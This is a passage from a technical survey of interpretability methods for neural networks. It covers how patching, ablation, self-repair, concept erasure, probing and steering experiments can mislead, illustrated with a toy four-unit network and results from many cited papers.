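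A search that optimizes for larger effects tends to select such parts. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, the usual training objective produced a direction that moved the final answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained the search to match the effect of replacing the input instead of exceeding it, and most of the excess disappeared in tests across fourteen models. A very large effect from a learned direction is therefore no better evidence than one that matches the effect of replacing the whole state. By this standard, even the residual-stream direction that passed Makelov and colleagues' check is somewhat inflated, since patching the whole residual stream reduced the margin by only 123.6%.

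### Maps that can fit almost anything

Alignment search considers only rotations, but a network might encode a variable in a more complicated way. Allowing any reversible transformation would cover those cases, but it could also make an untrained network appear to match an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports interchange accuracies above 80% with non-linear maps on randomly initialised models. These models have not learned anything, so the accuracy must come mostly from the map. The paper concludes that matching a network to an algorithm is vacuous unless researchers limit the maps they allow.

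Rotations are much less flexible, but they can still fit random networks that are large enough. Geiger and colleagues ran their original search on random networks with 16 input dimensions. It could not raise interchange accuracy above chance in small networks, but accuracy increased once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. They took this as a sign that the search can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. The result supports that conclusion only for small layers, and current language models have very large ones. Researchers can run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and report both accuracies. The untrained copy then provides a baseline, much as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks do for probes.

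### Patched states that never occur naturally

A patched activation combines values from two inputs and may be one that no single input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that this is hard to avoid in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a class of inputs fills a disc of radius r in a layer with two neurons, with one input at the disc's right edge and another at its top. Taking the first neuron's value from the right-edge input and the second neuron's from the top input gives a point at distance r√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc. Given enough patches, the same happens for every shape except a box aligned with the neurons. The researchers also tested three common methods, including alignment search, on real networks. All three produced states further from natural states than natural states are from each other.

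Patching can put a network in a state it doesn't normally reach. This is harmless if later layers don't use the direction in which the state is unusual, since the output is then unaffected. But the unusual state can activate a pathway that the network never normally uses, and the output may still match the researcher's hypothesis. A patch may also change how the network would behave in situations that the experiment didn't test.

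Whether a departure from natural states matters depends on the claim. Patching u1 alone from a = 1 into a = 0 gives u1 = 1 and u2 = 0, which never occurs naturally because the two units are always equal. The patch correctly shows that the score can depend on u1 alone, but it would be misleading as evidence that the network ever has to resolve a conflict between u1 and u2. Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty during alignment search to keep patched states close to natural ones. In a test on a seven-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the departures without lowering interchange accuracy, so at least in that case the search did not need unnatural states to succeed.

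## Why a behaviour can survive ablation

Zeroing either u1 or u3 in the four-unit network does not reduce its performance, although the network uses u1 but not u3. In any ablation study, a small effect may mean that the unit is unimportant or that other units compensate for it. Researchers call it self-repair when a behaviour partly survives an ablation because the effects of other units change. They have found self-repair in many language models, but disagree about whether the other units become active in response to the damage or were already counteracting the ablated unit.

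### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022, while studying how GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence. When they ablated the name mover heads, which copy that name to the output, the model still did the task well because other heads made up for most of the loss. They called these heads backup name movers, and suspected that dropout during training had made the model robust to missing heads.

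In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, which ruled out dropout as a necessary cause. They gave a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured two effects on the logit of the model's preferred answer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is how far the logit falls when the researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although the researchers had expected it to be larger because later layers that rely on the missing output should also do worse.

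Later layers partly compensated for the ablation. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more, which is why the researchers named the effect after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the leading answer also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

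McGrath and colleagues use a toy equation to distinguish two reasons an ablation can leave the output unchanged. Let the output be y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u. If f = −x, a later part of the network always erases x, so y is 0 whether or not x is ablated. If f is instead 0 while x = u and becomes u when ablation sets x to 0, f acts as a backup and y stays at u. Before the ablation, x had no effect on the output in the first case but produced all of it in the second.

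### Rescaling and opposing neurons

These early results came from narrow tasks or from ablating whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary text, starting with a million tokens from the training data of a model called Pythia-1B. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and computed

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

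If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed some self-repair, but it was rarely complete. It also varied so much between tokens that a head's average self-repair is a poor guide to its self-repair on any one prediction. On some tokens, the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

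Part of this repair requires no response from any other head or neuron. Before it computes the logits, the model divides the final vector by a factor S, which is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

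Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.51 − 0.20 = 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. The amount of rescaling also depends on the value that replaces the head's output, because zero ablation tends to shorten the vector most.

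Opposing neurons account for another part of self-repair. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7x. The head's direct effect is x, but ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. By the definition above, that is 0.7x of self-repair, although no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda found such neurons in the final MLP layers of several models, and a few of them often produced much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt.

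Self-repair in the GPT-2 name task has more than one cause. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), Callum McDougall and colleagues report that the two negative name movers explain 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are ablated. These two heads suppress the name less because it is being copied less. Other heads had no large negative effect beforehand and began to raise the margin only after the ablation, which looks more like a real backup.

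Even so, "backup" may be a misleading name for these heads. Rushing and Nanda saw them copying names in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. The heads also started copying names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. One speculative explanation is that both types of head respond to the same signal that a name needs copying, and that the name movers, which mostly come earlier, normally cancel it. This can't be the general rule, since induction heads and previous token heads don't seem to have backups of this kind.

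### Finding backups by conditional co-ablation

A backup is hard to find because ablating it alone does little while the main units are working. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore measure each candidate twice, with the main units present and with them removed. The researcher supplies the main set S, and for each other unit u:

1. Ablate u in the intact model and record how the logits change, δ(u) = z₀ − z_u.
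2. Ablate S and record the new logits, z_S.
3. Ablate S and u together and record the further change, δ(u | S) = z_S − z_(S and u).
4. Compute growth(u) = E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u)), and rank the units by it.

E measures the size of a change as its variance across all tokens, weighted by the probabilities the intact model gives them and averaged over prompts. A shift that is the same for every token has no variance and wouldn't alter the predictions. Shapley averaging measures a unit's effect across many different sets of removed units, whereas this method uses only the set the researcher names. The difference δ(u | S) − δ(u) still captures every interaction between u and the members of S, including those that involve several members at once.

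The four-unit network illustrates this on the input a = 1, using the change in the score in place of E. With u1 present, zeroing u2 leaves the score at +1. Zeroing u1 alone also leaves it at +1, but zeroing both lowers it to −1. The effect of u2 therefore grows from 0 to 2 when u1 is zeroed, while the effect of u3 is 0 in both cases.

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to any score that examines each unit separately in the intact network. They construct a model with a prospective backup b and an irrelevant unit n, both with activation 1. Its logits are

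z = base + [q + (1 − q)·b]·w,

where q is 1 while the main set is present and 0 once it is gone, and w is the change in the logits that the main set produces. While q = 1, the term with b vanishes. Ablating b or n has no effect, and the gradient for each is zero. A score computed from activations, gradients and single ablations must therefore give them the same value. Once q = 0, ablating b removes w and ablating n still does nothing. The proof needs only one such network, so it shows that the blind spot exists without showing how often real backups fall into it.

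In GPT-2 small, ablating the three name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating the eight documented backups alone lowered it by 0.30. Ablating all eleven heads together lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their individual effects (0.67). Gong and colleagues then ranked the other 141 heads by growth. This ranking identified the documented backups with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best of the standard scores computed on the intact network. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, which suggests that much of the information comes from comparing the intact and ablated networks. However, only four of the eight top-ranked heads were documented backups.

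The heads that stand out when the name movers are removed do not stand out after similarly severe damage elsewhere. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the margin and in how far they shifted the model's output. Removing these sets instead gave an average AUROC of about 0.40, which is worse than chance. Rescaling doesn't explain the result either, because the AUROC rose to 0.983 when the researchers held the normalization at its intact values.

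Correlating the size of each head's output with that of the name movers is much simpler and came close, scoring 0.93 without ablating anything. The proof doesn't rule this out, because a correlation compares a unit with the main set instead of examining it alone. But when the researchers removed each method's top eight heads along with the name movers, conditional co-ablation came nearer to the result of removing the documented backups. Its margins differed from that result by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.79 for correlation and 1.24 for random heads. The advantage over random choice is modest, partly because the documented list may be incomplete.

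Only GPT-2's name task has documented backups, so tests elsewhere are less direct. For four types of head in GPT-2, the growth score agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the heads selected using the growth score together with the main induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, but it did more damage than removing the next-strongest induction heads in only five of them.

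### Ablation as a dose

Complete removal gives a single before-and-after comparison, which can't show whether other units respond gradually or only past some threshold. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) instead varied how much of a unit's signal remained. They asked instruction-tuned versions of four language models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

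Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement and a′ its activation on the partner. With m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a, setting the neuron to a value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the partner's value, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between them and no longer distinguishes the two statements. Any ablation gives some dose λ on this scale, often an unexpected one. For example, if a neuron outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and +2 on the false one, which doubles it. Mean ablation has an average dose near 0 when the two kinds of statement are equally common. But because the formula divides by Δ, pairs with nearly equal activations can get large doses, up to 5.1 in size in these experiments.

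For each later unit r, the researchers replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, while keeping the core at the chosen dose. The fall in the margin is the unit's contribution, E. Their claim is that

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ,

where own_r is a constant and γ_r is a fixed gain. A unit with a positive gain is a relay, which passes on the core's signal. One with a negative gain is a counterweight, and its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. The fitted line for one neuron in Gemma is −0.195 − 0.653λ. In the intact model it lowers the margin by about 0.85, at the midpoint by about 0.20, and with the signal fully reversed it *raises* the margin by about 0.46. Someone who saw only the two ends might conclude that the neuron had come to the rescue.

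Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions that the core could affect, most of them single neurons. They chose these directions because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. By the researchers' criterion, 68 of the 81 follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The criterion is only that the gain is reliably different from zero, so the count isn't evidence that the responses are linear.

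The researchers tested the lines on held-out doses, fitting them at 1, 0 and −1 and then running the experiment at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the new results, depending on the model. Joining the measured points on either side with straight lines predicted these results better, so the responses are smooth and roughly straight but slightly curved. Beyond λ = −1, the responses level off and the formula fails. All these results come from one task with a one-word answer.

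The same researchers applied the method to GPT-2's name task, with two of the three name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they tested had a reliable gain and a nearly linear response, and all seven were counterweights. One of the negative name movers had the largest gain, −0.89, and the next largest was −0.13.

### Switching on or letting go

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant units that an ablation activates. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the ablation only releases opposition to the main signal that was already there. Gradually reducing the main signal could distinguish the two accounts. A dormant unit's activity should stay flat until the signal falls below some level and then rise, whereas a component that already opposed the signal should respond at once, in proportion to the reduction.

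Gong and colleagues ran such an experiment, and the results support the dose account. When they reduced the name movers' output by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the documented backups' output grew by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%, which is almost exactly linear. But these figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts, and heads that switch on at different levels could produce the same smooth average.

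An active unit can also look dormant. One neuron in Mistral has the fitted line 0.095 − 0.093λ. It contributes only 0.002 in the intact model (λ = 1), because the constant and the core's influence nearly cancel, but 0.095 at the midpoint (λ = 0). A researcher who ablated the core would see a seemingly useless neuron become useful, although its response to the core had not changed.

There is also evidence for standing opposition in models with nothing ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). When they strengthened or weakened a layer's output, the next layer's opposition changed almost in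 proportion. Removing the output entirely could make the next layer reinforce the removed direction instead of opposing it. This reversal doesn't prove there is a switch, because a linear response can also change sign. The pattern is absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the self-repair that Wang and colleagues first saw there.

The four-unit network allows a third possibility, in which the covering unit does nothing new. As u1 is lowered from 1 to 0 on the input a = 1, the effect of zeroing u2 is 2 − 2·u1, which rises linearly from 0 to 2. But u2 stays at 1 throughout and never opposes u1. The effect grows only because u1 on its own falls further short of the cap. A growing ablation effect, even a linear one, therefore doesn't show that a unit has changed its behaviour.

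Freezing a unit at its normal output after the ablation tests whether the repair depends on that unit changing its output. Freezing u2 would have no effect, since its output hasn't changed. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight documented backup heads after removing the name movers, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so part of the repair depends on those heads changing their output.

A counterweight responds as soon as the signal starts to fall, while a switch responds only after most of the signal has gone. Telling them apart requires small interventions that keep the signal close to normal, with the response measured for each head on each prompt. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their account would fail for a unit that has almost no coupling to the core in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation. Head 6 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small is a good candidate. Gong and colleagues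 found that its direct contribution to the margin tripled, from 0.07 to 0.21, when they removed the name movers, while Ahmad and colleagues could not distinguish its gain from zero. These results don't yet conflict outright, because Gong and colleagues zeroed three heads and measured a direct effect, while Ahmad and colleagues swapped in replacement values for two heads and measured a total effect. The head also had a reliable gain in a second version of the dose analysis, which used a different reference for the replacement values. Applying the same graded intervention and the same measure to this head would show whether it acts as a counterweight or a switch.

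## Testing whether the network uses what a probe finds

Researchers who find a property with a probe usually want to know whether the network uses it, and the obvious test is to interfere with the direction the probe reads. Redundancy can hide the property from this test. If a layer carries the same information along many directions, removing it from one of them may change nothing, just as zeroing u1 changes nothing while u2 is there.

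Researchers use three methods to test whether a network uses a property that a probe has found. They delete the probe's direction from the activations, erase the property until no probe of a given kind can decode it, or steer the network by pushing its activations along the direction. Deletion and erasure are meant to test whether the network needs what was removed, which researchers judge by whether performance drops. Steering tests whether a change along the direction is enough to change the output.

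### Deleting one direction

Let h be a layer's activation vector and w the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. Deleting the probe's direction means computing

h′ = h − (h·w)w.

The product h·w is the amount of w in the activation. The subtraction makes this amount zero on every input, so the original probe can no longer tell inputs apart. Steering uses h′ = h + λw, where λ sets the strength and sign of the change.

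In the four-unit network, a probe that puts all its weight on u1 is right on every input. Deleting the probe's direction sets u1 to 0, and the network still answers correctly because u2 is intact. A new probe trained on the altered activations is also right on every input.

Another equally accurate probe might spread its weight evenly over u1, u2 and u3, which gives the direction w = (1, 1, 1)/√3. When a = 1, h·w is √3, so deleting this direction subtracts 1 from each of the three units and leaves them at 0, where they already are when a = 0. No probe can now recover a, and the network outputs "0" for every input.

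| Deleted | Accuracy of a new probe | Score on a = 1 | Score on a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | +1 | −1 |
| u1 | 100% | +1 | −1 |
| u3 | 100% | +1 | −1 |
| u1 and u2 | 100% | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1, 1)/√3 across u1 to u3 | 50% | −1 | −1 |

Two equally accurate probes therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the network needs a. The row for u1 and u2 shows the reverse mistake. The behaviour fails, but a new probe can still read a from u3, so a large drop in performance doesn't show that the layer no longer contains the property.

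Steering by 1 along u1 or u3 amounts to patching that unit. Steering along u1 can therefore flip the answer when a = 0 but not when a = 1, and steering along u3 never flips it.

### Erasing the property

Erasure methods continue where a single deletion stops. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, originally to remove information such as gender from the vectors that language systems use for words. The procedure is:

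1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the probe's null space, the set of vectors to which its weights give zero. With a single weight vector, this is the deletion formula above. With one weight vector per class, it deletes all of them.
3. Train a new probe on the activations that result.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.

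In the four-unit network, this takes one round if the first probe spreads its weight evenly, but three if the probes happen to pick u1, then u2, then u3. In the three-round case, the behaviour already fails after the second round.

Erasing a property from a representation only prevents certain kinds of probe from finding it. After 35 rounds of erasure on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still recovered gender 85% of the time. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this, since the method is only designed to block linear classifiers. Later layers of a real network aren't linear, so they might still use the remaining gender information.

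The method can also delete far more than necessary. Mean projection takes less computation and deletes the direction between the classes' average activations. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one such projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds did, and disturbed the similarities between words less.

A further method, *LEACE* (2023), finds the smallest change that removes all linear information about the property. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives its general formula, which for a property with two values simplifies to

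h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ, with w = Σ⁺δ.

Here μ is the mean activation, δ is the difference between the two class averages, and Σ⁺ is the (pseudo)inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. The formula uses a probe's weights to detect the property but subtracts it along the activation pattern, directly applying the distinction between weights and patterns that Haufe and colleagues described.

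LEACE preserves the mean activation, so in the four-unit network it sets u1, u2 and u3 to their mean. The network then outputs "1" for every input, as it does under mean ablation. Both erasures correctly show that the network depends on a.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by erasing it. If a model relies on a property for a task, erasing that property should make the model worse at the task. They used iterative nullspace projection to erase properties from the final layer of BERT, then measured how often the model still predicted the right word. In the experiments below, the word was visible in the input, and the intact model was right 94% of the time.

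| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | After deleting as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
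| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can find the starts and ends of phrases quite well (always guessing the more common class would score about 59%), yet erasing this information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses it in earlier layers and no longer needs it at the end. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable relationship with the damage from erasure, though six is a small sample for detecting one.

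The last column is a control, because deleting hundreds of directions damages the model regardless of what they contain. A second control gives the model back the correct labels and retrains its output layer. If the erasure removed only the labelled property, performance should recover. It recovered to 97% for the 12 parts of speech, but only to 74% for grammatical dependencies. Erasing dependencies deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's layer, leaving only 30, so the result is weak evidence that BERT uses dependencies in particular.

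*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran three of these tests. The original method failed its control in two of them, because deleting random directions lowered word accuracy more than erasing the property did. Word accuracy was 8.7% after erasing dependencies and 4.7% after deleting 779 random directions. For fine-grained parts of speech, it was 14.6% after erasure and 4.9% after random deletion.

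Mean projection removed 41 directions for dependencies and 45 for fine-grained parts of speech. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by less than half a point, while erasing the properties lowered it to 79.5% for dependencies and 65.4% for parts of speech. With LEACE, accuracy was 86.8% and 71.0%. Newly trained probes confirmed that both methods had removed nearly all the linear information about the properties. BERT therefore does seem to use dependencies when it predicts words, but removing them accounts for a drop of about 7 to 15 points, rather than the 87 suggested by the original figures.

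### When the deletion removes something else

Random deletions can't show whether a probe uses a different property that correlates with the intended one. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even under ideal conditions. In their example, a layer has one feature for a person's profession and another for gender, and a classifier predicts profession from the first alone. A gender probe can still use the profession feature when the two properties correlate, even though the gender feature is enough to predict gender perfectly.

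A probe trained to predict gender also uses the profession feature if profession and gender correlate among the examples closest to its decision boundary. Standard training favours the probe with the widest gap between the classes, and putting a little weight on profession widens the gap. The probe's direction therefore includes some profession as well as gender. Deleting that direction removes some of the information about profession and mixes gender into what is left, so a classifier that ignored gender before the deletion may depend on it afterwards.

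The four-unit network shows the same thing. A probe that computes u3 − u4 gets 0 when a = 1 and −1 when a = 0, so it always identifies a correctly. Deleting the probe's direction, (1, −1)/√2 across these two units, leaves u4 at 1 when a = 1 but lowers it to 0.5 when a = 0. The margin on a = 0 then falls from 1 to 0.5. This fall comes entirely from the change in u4, the same dormant pathway that can mislead patching. The network ignores u3, but the fall could be mistaken for evidence that it uses the information there.

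Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers they had trained not to use a given concept. One classifier detected whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never", which are more common in contradictions. Erasing a concept that the classifier doesn't use should not affect its predictions, but iterative nullspace projection reduced its accuracy to chance, except when the researchers had balanced the data so that negation and contradiction were uncorrelated. Amnesic probing would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the classifier relied on negation.

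Stopping the erasure early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task, by the time accuracy began to drop, the classifier depended on the unwanted concept more than it had at the start. Mean projection and LEACE have the same problem, because a correlated feature also contributes to the difference between class averages. A fall in performance after erasure is therefore much better evidence that the network uses the property when the property and the task are uncorrelated in the data, or when the researcher has shown that the same erasure does not harm a classifier known to ignore the property.

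### Refitting the probe

Many studies still delete a single direction and use the change in performance to test whether the network needs that direction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checked what such deletions remove by training a new probe on the altered activations. The small sequence models in the study, including transformers and recurrent networks, each learned one of three tasks: tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (parity), tracking the result of a series of permutations, or counting open brackets.

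In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. The deletion had hardly removed any of the property, but it lowered task accuracy by close to a third on the bracket task. On the other two tasks, accuracy fell by at most 4.9%. Neither result shows whether the network needs the property, since the property was still there in both cases. The large drop shows only that the network is sensitive to one direction.

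Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection with a limit of 100 directions, and measured the relative loss,

(intact accuracy − accuracy after erasure) / (intact accuracy − chance),

so that 1 means the network has fallen to guessing. For parity and permutations, the loss was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and model. Random subspaces of the same size cost at most 0.039. Representations that seemed useless when Jiang deleted one direction turned out to support most of the performance.

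The same held for two pretrained language models that Jiang fine-tuned on parity. Erasure lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 in Pythia-160M and by 0.89 in Mamba-130M, which uses a running state instead of attention. Erasing matched random subspaces lowered it by only 0.024 and 0.013, respectively.

These two figures are rough. The erasure was incomplete. After up to 256 deletions, new probes still scored 54% in Pythia and 64% in Mamba (chance is 50%), because a layer with 768 dimensions holds the information in so many ways. Results also differed greatly between the four fine-tuned copies of each model, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. The random subspaces had the same dimension as the erased ones, but the activations may not vary as much within them. The comparison is even weaker on the bracket task, because deleting 256 random directions reduced Pythia's performance by 0.42.

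In one small Mamba network, by contrast, erasing parity took 23 directions. A new probe then scored 51.4%, and the network still solved the task as well as before. The layer had held parity in a form that any linear probe could read, but the network did not need it there in that form. Single-direction studies often claim to have found this result.

### Which parts of a direction the model uses

A probe's direction can mix components the model uses with components it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated the two in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. They told the model to answer factual questions incorrectly and took a direction in layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features.

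They ranked these features in two ways. One ranking measured how closely a feature's direction lines up with the probe's. The other used gradients to measure how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to the feature. The two rankings had little in common, with only about 12% overlap among the top features. The researchers then ablated different groups and counted how often the answer flipped:

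- Features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers when there were 16 of them and 27% when there were 54.
- The same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%.
- Random features flipped 1%.

Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. The probe therefore used the probe-only features, even though the model made little use of them.

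The features with the highest gradients alone flipped only 5.4% of answers, even though features chosen by gradient would be expected to affect the output. Many of them may be nearly inactive on these prompts. A set of 16 features chosen by their contribution to the probe's reading, which also depends on how strongly each feature fires, flipped 17.6%. The probe therefore does contain useful information about what drives the model, but its weights should not be interpreted without the feature activations.

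Deleting the whole truth direction flipped 18.1% of answers, which is good evidence that the direction affects behaviour. It can't show that the model produces the other 82% of answers without information about truth, because deleting one direction rarely removes all the information about a property. The shared features also may not represent truth. In one test, ablating them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Ablation would produce much the same pattern if the features encoded a general leaning towards the word "True".

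Tiwari and colleagues studied one model, one layer and one task. When they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features still did better, but by a smaller margin (12.2% against 8.5%).

### Steering along a probe's direction

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tracked readability and steering during training. Xun used Pythia, a family of language models released with saved copies from many points in training. For six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points each, Xun trained probes to read the variable that four simple kinds of task depend on. To test steering, Xun added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the activations at one layer and compared the change in the margin with the change from random directions of the same length.

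The probes decoded the variable almost perfectly from step 1,000, the earliest point tested, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size. The models took much longer to use the variable in their answers. The AUROC of the largest model's own margin rose from 0.52 at step 1,000 to 0.91 at step 143,000.

Steering had almost no effect. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training step, it was indistinguishable from a random push. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it moved the answer the wrong way. It helped in only one, and that effect had vanished by the next saved copy. Xun used a threshold of two standard deviations, at which chance alone would produce about two exceptions in 48, so the five exceptions are not strong evidence that steering had an effect.

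How much the 43 null results show depends on the size of the push. In the largest model, the usual size of the activations' component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training. A push of length 1 was about 26 times the usual size at the start and less than half of it at the end, which makes the early reversals hard to interpret. Xun also tried other strengths, and the effects stayed flat in the null cases. But the noise level in the two largest models was about 0.03, and no steering effect at any size exceeded 0.016, so the experiment could have missed small effects. It also covers only narrow tasks and pushes at a single layer.

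The results do show that an accurate probe need not supply a good direction for steering, but not that the models ignore the variable.

Other directions can work much better. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for directions that stand for categories, such as "part of France". To change the model's completion of "Paris is part of", they subtracted that direction at every layer and added the one for "part of Germany". They counted an intervention as a success if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

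For Llama 3.1 8B, this worked 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length. Directions from an ordinary linear classifier worked 35% of the time, and directions from class averages 16%. The most successful method builds its directions from derivatives, which measure how activations in a later layer respond to small changes in an earlier one. This gives it information about the network's behaviour that a probe does not use. The pushes were also larger than Xun's relative to the activations, and covered every layer, so the direction may not be the only reason the outcomes differed.

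Even these directions did not always steer the model well. In Qwen3 14B, they identified the right category for 80% of organisms, but steering along them changed the model's answer only 12% of the time. Sakata and colleagues take such cases as further evidence that a property can be decoded along a direction that has little effect on the output.

### Why a probe mispredicts an intervention

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) define the gap between probes and interventions precisely. They first prove that recorded activations and outputs generally can't determine what an intervention will do. Suppose we add 5·(u3 − u1) to the score of the four-unit network. Since u3 equals u1 on every ordinary input, the new term is zero and the records don't change. But pushing u3 alone would now change the score. The gradients of the original and modified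 networks differ, because a gradient measures the response even to changes that never occur naturally.

Let F(h) be the output and Δ(h) the change that an intervention makes to the activation h. The intervention's first-order effect, which is its effect if the output responded in a straight line, is

α = E[Δ(h)·∇F(h)],

where ∇F is the gradient and E is the average over inputs. This is the estimate that attribution patching uses. The probe's prediction, ρ, comes from fitting a straight line to the output as a function of the unit's activation, and multiplying its slope by the average change to the unit. Guo and colleagues prove that

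ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance.

The Stein residual is the difference between the slope the probe fits across inputs and the average local slope. Suppose a unit is always 0 or 1, and the output jumps from 0 to 1 when the unit passes 0.5. The fitted slope is 1, but the local slope is 0 at both values, so a small change to the unit doesn't change the output.

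The omitted-variable term arises because other units usually change along with the one the probe reads. The probe's estimate of that unit's effect therefore includes the effects of the others, whereas an intervention changes the unit alone. For example, a probe on u3 predicts that raising u3 by 1 will raise the score by 2. The real effect is zero, and the omitted-variable term accounts for the entire error.

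The edit–gradient covariance matters when the size of the change varies between inputs, as it does in an ablation. Zeroing a unit changes nothing on inputs where the unit is already 0 and a lot on inputs where it is active. If the output is insensitive to the unit on the inputs where it is active, multiplying the average change by the average gradient gives the wrong estimate of the ablation's average effect.

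The score rises from −1 to +1 as u1 goes from 0 to 1, so the fitted slope is 2. Zeroing u1 reduces u1 by 0.5 on average, so the probe predicts that the score will fall by 1, but the true effect is zero. Half of the error comes from the omitted variable, since the fitted slope for u1 includes the contribution of u2. The other half comes from the covariance, because u1 is active only when a = 1, which is exactly when the cap makes the score insensitive to u1. The third term, the Stein residual, is zero.

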